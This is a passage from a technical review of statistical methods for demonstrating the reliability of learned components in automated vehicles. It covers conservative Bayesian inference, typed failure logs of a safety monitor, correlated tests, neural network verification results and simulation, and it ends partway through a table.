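When the distribution of the versions is unknown, Zhao suggests considering a set of plausible distributions and reporting the lowest robustness among them. Suppose 5% of the low-sun cell is misclassified if the variation is sensor noise, 20% if it is uniform noise and 60% if it is glare. Using the glare figure would raise the estimated pfd from 0.61% to 1.4%. This approach takes its worst-case principle from CBI, but Zhao presents it as a direction for research and has not tested the whole method.

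Other follow-up work applies operational profiles to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates reliability at several levels, because a vendor may care about all tasks while a developer cares only about coding in Python. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks, drawn independently from the profile, without a failure. As Zhao recounts, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks were 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see a failure rate of 13%, and a user with the opposite mix would see 41%. Their chances of completing ten tasks without a failure would be 26% and 0.5%.

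*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the idea to workflows in which several language models cooperate. Its three inputs are each model's test results in several subdomains, a log of use, and the rule that combines the models' answers. For the weights it uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes how much the prior counts in total but leaves open how this amount is spread over the subdomains. If the log has M demands, of which mₖ fall in subdomain k, and the prior counts as much as a demands, the expected weight of the subdomain lies between

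mₖ/(M + a) and (mₖ + a)/(M + a)

In the toy example, with a = 2 and the failure shares held fixed, the 1,000 recorded images give an expected pfd between 0.61% and 0.65%. With 50 images in the same proportions, the range is 0.59% to 1.36%. The shorter log mainly raises the upper end, which is the end that matters for safety. The ordinary estimate of the weights would not show this effect. The upper end is the worst case over a set of priors, as in CBI, but the set contains only one family of distributions, so the result is less conservative than a worst case over every prior that fits the assessor's beliefs.

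## Coarse failure logs and dependent tests

The estimates in the previous section count every misclassification as the same kind of failure. But a classifier that vetoes a car's planned actions can fail by blocking a safe action or by allowing a dangerous one, and many logs record only that a failure happened. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad found that CBI is sometimes not conservative when the log omits the kind of failure. CBI searches for the worst prior but takes the test record and the statistical model as given. If the record lacks a relevant detail, or the model wrongly treats successive tests as independent, the result can be too optimistic even under the worst prior.

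Salako had already applied CBI to binary classifiers in 2020, in what the 2026 paper calls preliminary work.

### A monitor that allows or blocks

In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor receives the car's speed, the objects it is tracking and its next planned movement, then either allows the plan or intervenes. A false positive is an intervention against a safe plan, such as braking unnecessarily. A false negative is allowing a plan that would have broken a safety condition fixed in advance.

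If the monitor allowed a plan, what happened next usually shows whether that was the right decision. If it intervened, analysts must use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In an invented log excerpt, the monitor intervenes when a car travelling at 14.8 metres per second closes on an object 22.4 metres ahead. According to the reconstruction, the intervention was unnecessary, so it counts as a false positive. Two decisions later, with the object 20.9 metres ahead, the monitor allows a plan that it should have stopped, which is a false negative. The analysis treats these labels as correct, although reconstructions depend on assumptions.

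The assessor keeps only decisions that one software version made in similar conditions, for example on dry urban roads by day, at junctions with traffic lights and at 10 to 15 metres per second. In the example, this leaves 50,000 decisions, of which 49,996 are correct, two are false positives and two are false negatives.

Let u be the probability that a decision is a false positive and v the probability that it is a false negative, both as shares of all decisions. The monitor's pfd is u + v. With k₁ false positives and k₂ false negatives among n decisions, and k = k₁ + k₂, the probability of the record is proportional to

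u^(k₁) × v^(k₂) × (1 − u − v)^(n − k)

An assessor who knows only the total has to use (u + v)^k × (1 − u − v)^(n − k) instead.

### The four theorems

All four theorems keep the inputs θ, ε and p from the single-rate calculation. They differ in whether the log records failure types and in how the assessor bounds the failure rates from below. The assessor can give a single lower bound for the total, u + v, or make the stronger claim of a separate lower bound for each kind of error.

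| Theorem | Failure types in the log? | Floor | Worst-case confidence once a failure has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On the total | Above zero, and further clean operation raises it |
| 2 | No | On each type | The same as in Theorem 1, or higher if the two floors add up to more than the single one |
| 3 | Yes | On the total | Zero, permanently |
| 4 | Yes | On each type | Above zero, but sometimes far lower than in Theorems 1 and 2 |

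Each worst-case prior again has two points. It puts probability θ on the good monitor least likely to produce the record and 1 − θ on the bad monitor most likely to produce it.

For a record without failures, all four theorems give the same answer, because the probability of such a record, (1 − u − v)ⁿ, depends only on the sum u + v. With θ = 0.9 and the goal and claim from the running example, 95% confidence requires 69 million failure-free decisions.

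The confidence from Theorem 3 drops to zero at the first failure because a floor on the total rules out a monitor that never fails but allows one that makes only false negatives. Suppose the record contains a single false positive. The assessor's 90% confidence in the goal could all rest on monitors that never produce false positives, which the record has ruled out. Only the 10% on monitors that violate the claim would then remain, and no amount of clean operation afterwards could help. A death defeats the claim for a car for the same reason when the car's floor is zero.

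Separate floors prevent this, but they need justification. Salako and Muhammad point to published evaluations of similar classifiers. One compared 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets and found errors that persisted across them, and a later study analysed the recurring causes of both false alarms and missed pedestrians. An assessor unwilling to exclude very low rates should lower the floors, possibly to zero, which brings back the Theorem 3 result.

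### What the missing types can hide

The paper does not give a confidence for its 50,000 decisions, so the table below applies the theorems to them with an illustrative prior. The assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most one in 10,000 and wants to claim that it is at most one in 2,000. The floor is 5 × 10⁻⁷ for each kind of error, or 10⁻⁶ for the total. The other rows show the results if the same four failures had been split differently between the two kinds of error.

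| What the log shows | Worst-case confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four failures of unknown type (Theorems 1 and 2) | 91% |
| Two of each type (Theorem 4) | 91% |
| Three of one type and one of the other (Theorem 4) | 85% |
| Four of the same type (Theorem 4) | 0.4% |
| Any mix, with a floor only on the total (Theorem 3) | 0% |

The collapse in the fourth row is easier to understand if the record's probability is split into two factors. The first is the probability of four failures of any kind, and the second is the probability of the observed mix, which depends on the share of the monitor's errors that are false positives. If all four failures were false positives, the stated beliefs still allow a monitor that meets the goal but whose errors are false negatives 99.5% of the time. The chance that four errors from this monitor would all be false positives is less than one in a billion.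 A bad monitor whose errors are nearly all false positives would produce that mix almost every time, so the record looks like strong evidence for the bad monitor.

A split of two false positives and two false negatives does not weaken the claim here, but only because the floors are equal. The least favourable good monitor has both error probabilities at their floors, so half of its errors are false positives, as in the record.

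Using Theorem 1 or 2 on an untyped log can give an optimistic result, even though it assumes no knowledge of the types. The 91% would be badly optimistic if all four failures had been of one type. Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible split of the k failures and reporting the lowest, which is 0.4% in the example.

They prove that the worst-case confidence for an untyped log is never lower than the worst-case confidence for the least favourable split. For any one prior, the posterior confidence after k untyped failures is an average of the confidences for the possible splits, weighted by how probable each split is, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In their plot for two failures, Theorem 2 gives the highest confidence, followed by Theorem 1, then the lowest of Theorem 4's three splits, while Theorem 3 stays at zero.

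The advice is therefore not much use to an assessor who has only a floor on the total, because the lowest split is then zero after any failure. It works with separate floors, but the answer depends heavily on them. Raising each floor in the table's example from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ lifts the 0.4% to 99.9%. A floor of 10⁻⁵ can be too high for false negatives, even though few people would expect a learned monitor to make either error less than once in 100,000 decisions, because that floor also depends on how often the planner proposes something dangerous. If only one plan in a million is unsafe, false negatives cannot make up more than one decision in a million, so a floor of 10⁻⁵ is impossible.

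### Recovering from one failure

Salako and Muhammad also return to the question of how much clean operation would restore a claim after a single failure, using the running example's prior with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each kind of error. After 69 million clean decisions and one failure, the formulas for typed and untyped logs both give about 1.5 billion more clean decisions, so at this scale it hardly matters whether the log records the type of error.

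The gap appears for very long records. After about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions and one failure, the assessor who knows the failure's type needs about 10¹³ more clean decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor who doesn't. By that point, we would expect a monitor that just meets the goal to have failed about a hundred times, so a failure of unknown type is unsurprising and requires relatively few extra clean decisions. A failure of known type can still be surprising, because nearly all of a good monitor's errors might be of the other type.

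A fleet could not realistically drive 9 × 10¹¹ miles, but it might make that many decisions. If 4,000 cars each made ten decisions a second without a break, they would reach that number in about 260 days. Labelling all those decisions would be harder, and it is doubtful that each one counts as a separate test.

Salako and Muhammad compare their result with one by Popov, who assessed a vehicle in two ways, using a Bayesian model that distinguishes its operating modes and a CBI model that pools them. The pooled assessment was not always the more conservative. Salako and Muhammad think CBI's guarantee that no prior can give a lower figure applies only to priors used with the same evidence and model.

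### When one test affects the next

Independence is doubtful for such a monitor because neighbouring decisions concern almost the same scene. In the invented log, the gap to the object ahead shrinks by about 0.7 metres between decisions, which takes a tenth of a second at that closing speed. At that pace, the 50,000 decisions amount to 83 minutes of driving. If the monitor misjudges one decision, it will probably misjudge the next.

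Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster. The inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system that enters a region of such inputs may stay there for a while. A failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. The environment can also become more demanding for a time, as when an aircraft enters turbulence or driving conditions suddenly change.

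They use a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. It keeps the pfd, x, and adds one parameter, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The overall failure probability has to be the same at every step, which fixes the probability r that a failure follows a success:

x = xλ + (1 − x)r, so r = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes both come in bursts. If λ is smaller, failures are spread more evenly than they would be in independent tests.

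The chance of n clean tests is (1 − x)(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, and clustered failures can raise it greatly. The table shows this for a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 and is tested 100,000 times.

| λ | Average length of a burst of failures | Chance of 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | never ends | 99.99% |

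With λ at 0.99, the system enters a burst of failures about once in a million tests. It still fails on one demand in 10,000 overall, but a clean record of 100,000 tests is very weak evidence about that rate. In the last row, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean record is 99.99% however many tests there are.

### Doubting independence

An assessor seldom knows λ or has grounds to be certain that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents the first CBI model that lets an assessor remain unsure about dependence. The assessor states one probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated and another that they are negatively correlated. CBI then finds the worst-case combination of these probabilities with the prior for the pfd.

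The example is a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the target for a backup shutdown system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Three assessors each have a complete prior for the pfd with a mean of exactly 10⁻⁴. Their prior confidence in the claim is 60%, 63% and 83%. Each assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation.

At first, the conservative confidence stays close to the figure that assumes independence. With more clean tests, the figure that assumes independence rises towards certainty, while the conservative one rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. For the assessor who starts at 63%, the formula gives a conservative confidence that peaks at about 83% after some 20,000 clean tests, then falls to 65% after 100,000 and 17% after a million. An assessor who assumed independence would report 95% after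 the first 20,000.

The fall has the same cause as the last row of the table above. The worst case puts the 5% on a system that violates the claim and has λ = 1, and clean tests never count against that system. But they slowly count against every system with independent failures and a pfd above zero, including those that satisfy the claim, so eventually the λ = 1 system is the only plausible explanation left.

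Doubt about negative correlation between tests has almost no effect on what can be claimed from a failure-free record. Even with λ = 0, where a failure never follows a failure, the chance of failing after a success is x/(1 − x), which is almost equal to x when x is tiny.

### Small doubts and large effects

The other 2022 paper by Salako and Zhao replaces the complete prior with the usual θ and ε. Write δ for the prior probability of positive correlation, assumed to be no more than 1 − θ. After n clean tests, the worst-case odds in favour of the claim are approximately

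θe^(−εn) / [(1 − θ − δ)e^(−pn) + δ]

When δ = 0, this is the ordinary CBI formula. If there is any doubt (δ > 0), the odds cannot exceed θ/δ. The formula gives these results for the running example with θ = 0.9.

| Prior probability δ that outcomes are positively correlated | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Highest confidence that any clean record can give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | approaches 100% |
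| 1% | 82 million | 98.8% |
| 3% | 132 million | 96.6% |
| 5% | never reached | 94.4% |

The closer the target is to certainty, the less doubt about independence a test can tolerate. With a 95% target, a 1% doubt adds about 13 million miles, which is manageable. With a 99% target, the same doubt makes the claim unreachable, whereas a test that assumed independence would need 222 million miles.

Salako and Zhao give an example of this kind in which a system has passed 100,000 tests and the assessor wants the smallest pfd bound that can be claimed with 99% confidence. If the tests are independent and the goal is 10⁻⁵, the bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound becomes 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times weaker and useless as a safety claim. The published bounds imply a prior confidence of about 70%. With that value, the formula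 gives a bound nearer 0.26 than 0.1, though the difference has no practical effect. In the same calculation, the bound weakens abruptly from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.04 as the probability of positive correlation rises from 0.25% to 0.27%.

If a system might contain no faults at all and the goal is a pfd of exactly zero, clean tests never count against a good system, so the confidence rises to a ceiling of about θ/(θ + δ) and stays there. With θ = 0.7 and δ = 1%, the ceiling is 98.6%. This approach suits a simple nuclear protection system but not a learned driving system, for which the confidence eventually falls.

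### The earlier view that dependence hardly matters

In their 2020 safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues had been less concerned about dependence. Citing two earlier studies, they wrote that they believed the effect of assuming independence is negligible when failures are absent or rare, but that this needed further study, preferably by conservative methods. Zhao is a co-author of all three papers, so the later work partly answers a question he had left open.

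The two views conflict less than they appear to. For a given pfd, clustering multiplies the number of failure-free tests needed by about 1/(1 − λ). If λ is one half, the number doubles, which would change the conclusion of few safety arguments. Salako and Zhao mention a classical analysis by Chen and Mills that also found little change when the correlation was modest. The large effects Salako and Zhao report come from the worst case, which sets λ to 1 because the assessor has not ruled it out.

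Whether that is reasonable depends on what λ = 1 means. Taken literally, it means that every mile after a fatal one is also fatal, which is not a realistic worry for a car. Salako and Zhao have in mind more ordinary reasons why a clean record might give no information about the pfd. The test cases might be unrepresentatively easy, or the checks on the results might miss some failures. The equivalents in a road test would be a fleet that kept to easy routes and a reporting system that lost incidents. More miles of the same kind would not expose either problem. On this reading, δ is roughly the chance that the test is a poor guide to real use, and 1% or even 5% doesn't seem too high.

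If the worry is only about bursts of failures, the assessor can add a belief that neither paper includes, an upper limit on λ. Suppose the 5% doubt in the table above covers only correlations with λ up to 0.9, or bursts of ten miles on average. A bad car then takes ten times as many miles to expose as it would if its failures were independent. Reaching 95% confidence requires about 195 million fatality-free miles, whereas without the limit the same doubt ruled the claim out altogether. So an assessor who can defend a limit on clustering can still make the claim, but needs about 125 million more miles than under independence. Doubt about whether the test is representative can't be limited in this way and has to be settled with other evidence.

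### Failures that help

A failure during the test can make later failure-free operation stronger evidence of reliability. A system with λ = 1 never switches between success and failure, so a record that contains both rules it out. The worst case must then assume weaker clustering, and long failure-free runs are evidence against that case. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with a vehicle whose goal is 10⁻¹⁰ and claim is 10⁻⁸. They conclude that confidence can approach certainty after some failures, although each additional failure requires much more driving, and consecutive failures require more than isolated ones.

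The conclusion seems to hold only up to some record length. If the record has one isolated failure, its probability under the best-fitting car with clustered failures shrinks roughly as 1/n². Its probability under a car with independent failures that just meets the goal shrinks exponentially once n is well beyond 1/ε, which is 10 billion miles in the example. The second probability must eventually become the smaller one, so the worst-case confidence falls again for long enough records. No fleet will drive that many miles, but "approaches certainty" should not be taken as a limit.

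Some prior beliefs make testing pointless. If the record has isolated failures and the assessor's prior probability of positive correlation is at least θ, the confidence is zero regardless of later results. This is because every system that meets the goal could then be one whose failures never occur singly, and an isolated failure rules out all such systems. If the failures are consecutive, the confidence is zero when the prior probability of negative correlation is at least θ. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check before testing whether their beliefs are strong enough for them to learn anything from the test.

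### Checking the monitor's independence

Salako and Muhammad apply a similar check to their monitor in the 2026 paper. Their model has three states: correct decision, false positive and false negative. The probabilities for the next decision depend on the current state. The assessor assigns a probability η that the decisions are independent. The target error rate is one in 10,000 decisions, the claimed rate is one in 100, and each kind of error has a probability of at least 10⁻⁹.

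For clean records, the model that assumes independence gives the highest confidence, and the worst-case confidence falls as η falls. Every curve with some doubt about independence rises at first and then declines towards zero. The curves stay close to the independence curve for longer when η and θ are both near 1.

This example also shows why the check is needed. With θ = 0.9, the independent formula reaches 95% confidence in the claim after about 75 clean decisions. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes that many in under eight seconds, quite possibly while following the same car down the same street. The arithmetic is correct if the decisions are independent, but eight seconds of driving is too little evidence for the claim.

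An assessor can avoid part of the problem by choosing a larger unit as the test. Salako and Zhao allow a test to be a whole sequence of inputs and the software's responses, so one encounter with another vehicle could count as a single demand that fails if any decision in it was wrong. The 83 minutes in the invented log would then yield perhaps a few hundred demands instead of 50,000, and correspondingly less evidence. Successive encounters could still be dependent because of shared weather, routes or traffic.

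Both groups of results leave out some forms of dependence. In Klotz's model, each outcome depends only on the one before it, and λ stays the same for the whole test, so the model cannot represent a software update or a stretch of bad weather halfway through. It also uses one number for both persistent success and persistent failure, although a test that is too easy produces only persistent success. Salako and Zhao recommend generalising the model in small steps. An assessor who doubts an assumption repeats the calculation with a more general model that contains the original as a special case. If the confidence hardly changes, the simpler model was good enough for that claim. If it changes a great deal, the assessor needs evidence about the assumption before relying on the number.

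## Where prior confidence comes from, and why learned components rarely supply it

Most of the favourable figures so far started with an assessor who was already 90% sure that the system met its engineering goal. The odds formula can also run backwards. It then gives the confidence an assessor must have before the first mile if a road test without deaths is to end at 95%:

θ/(1 − θ) = 19 × e^(−(p − ε)n)

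The table uses the running example, with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its last column gives the number of earlier systems, all of which met the same goal, that would justify the θ in that row, according to the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for developers' records.

| Fatality-free miles | Driving time for RAND's 100 cars | θ needed for 95% confidence | Earlier successes that would justify it |
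|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 days | 94.9% | 18 |
| 10 million | 5.5 months | 94.5% | 17 |
| 69 million | 3.2 years | 90% | 8 |
| 100 million | 4.6 years | 87% | 6 |
| 275 million | 12.5 years | 49% | 0 |

Ten million failure-free miles reduce doubt about the claim only from 5.5% to 5%, and a classical analysis of the same miles gives about 10% confidence in it. A developer who wants to make the claim after a few years of testing must therefore rely mostly on evidence gathered before the test.

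Zhao co-authored both the 2020 road-testing article and the 2021 paper on classifiers. In the 2021 paper, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the road-testing work showed how to combine knowledge about the learned components with driving data, but did not discuss where to get that knowledge.

### The record of similar systems

Zhao and colleagues would have an assessor start with earlier systems that developers had verified in the same way, and find what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long operation. The assessor would then lower that fraction to allow for doubts about the data.

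Automated driving has no such history yet. To count as a success in the table, an earlier car must have had a pfm of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the classical formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 27.5 billion fatality-free miles, and Waymo's whole record is about 1% of that. Eight successes would take 220 billion miles, about as many as all drivers in the United States cover in 25 days. A usable record could therefore build up once automated cars are common, but not in time to support claims about the first ones.

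Zhao and colleagues point out that even a long operating record cannot distinguish a system without design faults from one whose faults hardly ever cause a failure. They therefore set the engineering goal above the floor on the failure rate.

The assessor also has to decide which systems are similar. The Ariane 5 rocket reused inertial reference software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, and one value became too large for the space the program reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. An assessor who relied on the Ariane 4 flights would have had good grounds for a high θ, although Bishop and colleagues put the true probability of failure on the new trajectory at 100%.

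Similarly, a learned driving system moving to a new city may have an excellent record with the same software, gathered under conditions that never exposed one of its weaknesses.

### Careful development and "possible perfection"

Most confidence in conventional critical software comes from how engineers built it, which includes writing down requirements, following good practice, reviewing the code and testing it heavily. Littlewood and Rushby gave this evidence a probabilistic meaning with the idea of a "possibly perfect" system. The probability that such a system will never fail is the P_p of the earlier calculations. In Zhao and colleagues' reading, the work required by DO-178C, the civil aviation guideline for software, is best understood as collecting evidence of possible perfection.

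Nobody has a reliable way to convert good development and verification practice into a numerical level of confidence. Bishop and colleagues call the question of how much confidence good practice should generate "a separate problem". They cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of a failed start on each flight, as a warning that expensive development and verification can miss a serious fault. About 200 realistic start-ups would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

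Suppose an assessor had given that software a 90% probability of being perfect and assigned the other 10% to the fault it actually contained. Twenty successful start-ups would have raised confidence in its perfection to 92%. The fault would go undetected through 20 start-ups about 74% of the time, so the test would probably have strengthened a false belief. CBI takes the 90% as given, so it cannot detect such an error.

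Statistics on past projects could in principle correct an assessor's judgement of how a development process affects failure rate. The assessor would need to know, for many projects that followed a given process, how many of the resulting systems had a failure rate below some bound. Very reliable systems have failure rates too low to measure, so the link between process and failure rate remains a matter of judgement even for conventional software.

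Learned components are also hard to specify, and a system can only be perfect relative to a correct specification of what it should do. For a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers can write the specification as a rule, such as a temperature above which the reactor must stop, and check the code against it. No one can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The training data stand in for the rule, and Zhao and colleagues note that a dataset describes the problem incompletely at best.

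### The 2020 framework for neural networks

Zhao and colleagues tried to extend the idea of possible perfection to neural networks in their 2020 safety framework. They equate a classifier's pfd with its generalisation error, split that error into three parts and match each part to a stage of development.

| Part of the error | Meaning | Stage meant to estimate or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | The error of the best possible classifier, which still fails when an image is ambiguous | Deciding whether to use a network, and preparing the data |
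| Approximation error | How much worse the best network of the chosen design is than the best possible classifier | Choosing the design, such as the number of layers |
| Estimation error | How much worse the trained network is than the best network of that design | Training |

Suppose the best possible classifier would mislabel 0.1% of images, the best network of the chosen design 0.3%, and the trained network 0.9%. The three parts of the trained network's error are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. A bigger network could reduce the second part and better training could reduce the third, but neither could reduce the first.

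In the framework, careful development aims to bring the approximation and estimation errors to zero. A network is "possibly perfect" if the assessor has some confidence that both are zero, so that its pfd equals the Bayes error. This is a weaker kind of perfection than Littlewood and Rushby's, because the network still fails. If the Bayes error is 0.1%, no amount of failure-free operation can support a bound below 0.1%, just as no amount of driving can support a bound below the engineering goal.

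The split shows what each stage is for, but it doesn't give a probability. In the example, an assessor with labelled images can estimate the total of 0.9%. Measuring the separate parts would require the best possible classifier and the best network of that design, and nobody has either. Having several people label the same images can indicate how many are ambiguous, although the labellers may share the same mistakes.

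To support the idea that confidence in zero error is attainable, Zhao and colleagues cite research on training methods that find the best possible settings for a network. That research concerns error on the training data. A network can reproduce every training label and still misclassify new images, so the research does not address most of the estimation error.

After training, the framework adds evidence from engineers' analysis of the finished network, such as verification of its robustness, and from monitors that check during operation that the assumptions behind the analysis still hold. The assessor can then express the resulting belief as a limit on the expected pfd, a confidence bound on the pfd, a probability that the pfd is zero, or a minimum probability of passing a given number of tests. These forms differ in strength. An expected pfd of at most m guarantees only 1 − m/ε confidence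 that the pfd is at most ε, so to guarantee 90% confidence in a goal, the expected pfd must be at most a tenth of that goal.

Zhao and colleagues call it an open challenge to link lifecycle activities quantitatively to the generalisation error. They work out an example only for robustness verification. For the other activities, they expect to need expert judgement and a repository of networks that developers built in similar ways. They also lack a rigorous way to set the confidence in a verification result, and suggest using formal methods for eliciting expert opinion and statistics on how often verification tools are wrong.

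The wider argument has other gaps. If a learned component works alongside a second system, an assessor has to divide the reliability target between them, which is hard because both may fail in the same difficult situation. CBI assumes independent trials and an unchanging operational profile, and its published theorems cover only some combinations of prior belief and claim. The framework also applies only to networks that stay fixed in operation.

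### What proofs about a network cover

In the framework's example of robustness verification, ε is the fraction of the input space that the proofs do not cover, and the assessor's doubts about the tool and the labels determine 1 − θ.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with inputs on a line, where proofs can cover much of the input space. If the proved regions covered 90% of the line, ε would be 10%. But for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, a region in which every pixel may change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range fills at most about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the input space. Such regions around all 60,000 training images would together cover at most about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, so ε would be practically 100% and θ would be useless.

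A uniform profile is unrealistic for images because real digits occupy a tiny part of the space, and Zhao and colleagues use it only for illustration. A realistic profile would still help less than one might hope, because the next photograph a car takes almost never differs from an already verified one by only a slight change in brightness.

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows how far verification tools have come. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points by proving that the property holds throughout the region or by finding an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 scored sets of problems in the regular track and nine in an extended one. *The 7th International Verification of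 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular sets with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 94% of the regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Both reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

The 94% is a share of problems that researchers proposed for a time-limited competition, and many of the regions are very small. In a set about indoor robots, the network's answer must stay the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The object detection set uses a simplified version of YOLOv2, with a much smaller network at its core and images of 52 × 52 pixels. The 45 problems in the traffic sign set use only nine photographs, each with five region sizes.

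The traffic sign networks also show how much a result depends on where the images come from. One network recognised 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs, and a proof about a German photograph does not address that drop.

The most useful figures for an assessor come from six image classifiers that one of the organisers trained to be easy to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

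| Classifier | Largest change to each pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 | Images classified correctly | Images classified correctly and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |
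| TinyImageNet, wide | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Even if an assessor generously assumes that future images will resemble the test images, the proofs for the first classifier support a pfd no better than about 34%, including errors that small changes to the image would cause. Counting mistakes on unaltered images gives 16.5%. The proofs are valuable against someone who deliberately alters images, but for ordinary use they give a weaker bound than testing does. Both figures are more than a thousand times higher than the one failure in 10,000 demands that CBI analyses of conventional protection systems usually address.

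Dong and colleagues prefer probabilities to absolute proofs for a related reason. A network is perfectly robust only if it withstands every allowed change to every input, which networks hardly ever do in practice. They offer the estimates from their cell-based model as the prior knowledge that the road-testing work needed. Even the lowest estimate, a few hundredths of one percent, could support only a modest claim about a classifier, not a goal of 10⁻¹⁰.

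Errors in the tools are a smaller problem than how little of the car's future use the proofs cover. The organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN in 2026 and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. The counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. They may also miss some false proofs, because a false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample. Even so, an error rate near one in 3,000 would hardly affect a θ of 90%.

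The tools do much better on networks with a few meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the encounter, so engineers can write down properties that must hold over whole ranges of situations. In another set of problems, the tools check networks that certify the safety of simple controllers with two to six inputs, and must prove the property for every state in the allowed range. Proofs like these could justify a substantial θ if the properties are the right ones and the inputs are accurate. A car's planning or braking function might qualify if its inputs were reliable, but those inputs usually come from a network that interprets images.

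### Simulation

Simulation avoids the problem of accumulating enough miles. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would give about 66% classical confidence that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 27.5 billion would give 95%. Waymo had reached ten billion simulated miles by 2020. A company can also repeat the simulated testing for every software release, which it cannot do with road miles.

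Simulation cannot justify a higher θ than the assessor's confidence in the simulator. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the simulator does not understate the rate of fatal crashes. Even if the simulated record removed every other doubt, it would justify a θ of only 80%, and claiming parity with human drivers would still require 144 million fatality-free miles on the road. In Bishop and colleagues' example of a car on public roads, the decision-maker sets θ at a modest 80%, partly because nobody can be certain how realistic the simulations are.

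Raising that 80% is difficult because the important cases are rare. Real cars brake hard and have minor collisions often enough for a company to check its simulator's predictions of both, but checking the predicted rate of fatal crashes directly would require the road data that the simulation was supposed to replace. A simulator might also reproduce every familiar kind of crash accurately but omit an unfamiliar one, such as one caused by an unusual road closure.

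Choosing which situations to simulate raises similar questions. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that testing with sampled traffic scenarios still needs a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating the remaining risk and making claims about the simulator's fidelity.

Simulation can still be a useful source of prior confidence. It can rule out bad versions of a system at little expense, and an assessor who has seen a simulator predict real events correctly for several years has reason to trust it more. For a less extreme claim, such as one about the rate of minor collisions, road data could test the simulator's predictions within weeks.

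### A simple monitor beside the learned system

The most promising source of θ is an argument that relies as little as possible on the learned component. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design in which one channel drives the car, a checker examines its proposals, and a fallback brings the car to a safe state if the checker rejects them. If the checker and the fallback are simple and contain no learned parts, engineers can specify and verify them by conventional methods.

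Littlewood and Rushby's analysis of two-channel systems shows why this is attractive. Suppose the learned driver creates a potentially fatal situation with probability a per mile, and the monitor has probability b of not being perfect. A death requires the driver to fail and the monitor to be imperfect. Whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on the situation the car is in, so for given values of a and b the probability of a death per mile is at most

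a × b

With a = 10⁻⁶ and b = 1%, the product is 10⁻⁸, slightly better than the human rate. The learned driver in this example is nearly a hundred times worse than a human, and about three million clean miles would give 95% classical confidence that its rate is no higher than a. The assessor must still justify the claim that the monitor is perfect with 99% probability. Beliefs about a and b may also be linked. For instance, if the designers misunderstood some hazard, both could be higher than the assessor thinks.

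To be perfect, a monitor on a public road must recognise every dangerous situation in time and respond correctly, including situations its designers never imagined. Bishop and colleagues expect confidence in a monitor's perfection for mine trucks but not for consumer cars, though they allow that some manufacturer might try to make a monitor verifiable for the full range of hazards.

A good but imperfect monitor raises a different problem, because a measurement of its effectiveness on one vehicle does not apply to every other vehicle. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of dangerous approaches to fixed obstacles but only 50% of those to crossing pedestrians. The table shows the effect of using this monitor on two versions of a car.

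| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous approaches to fixed obstacles per million miles | 99 | 10 |
| Dangerous approaches to pedestrians per million miles | 1 | 5 |
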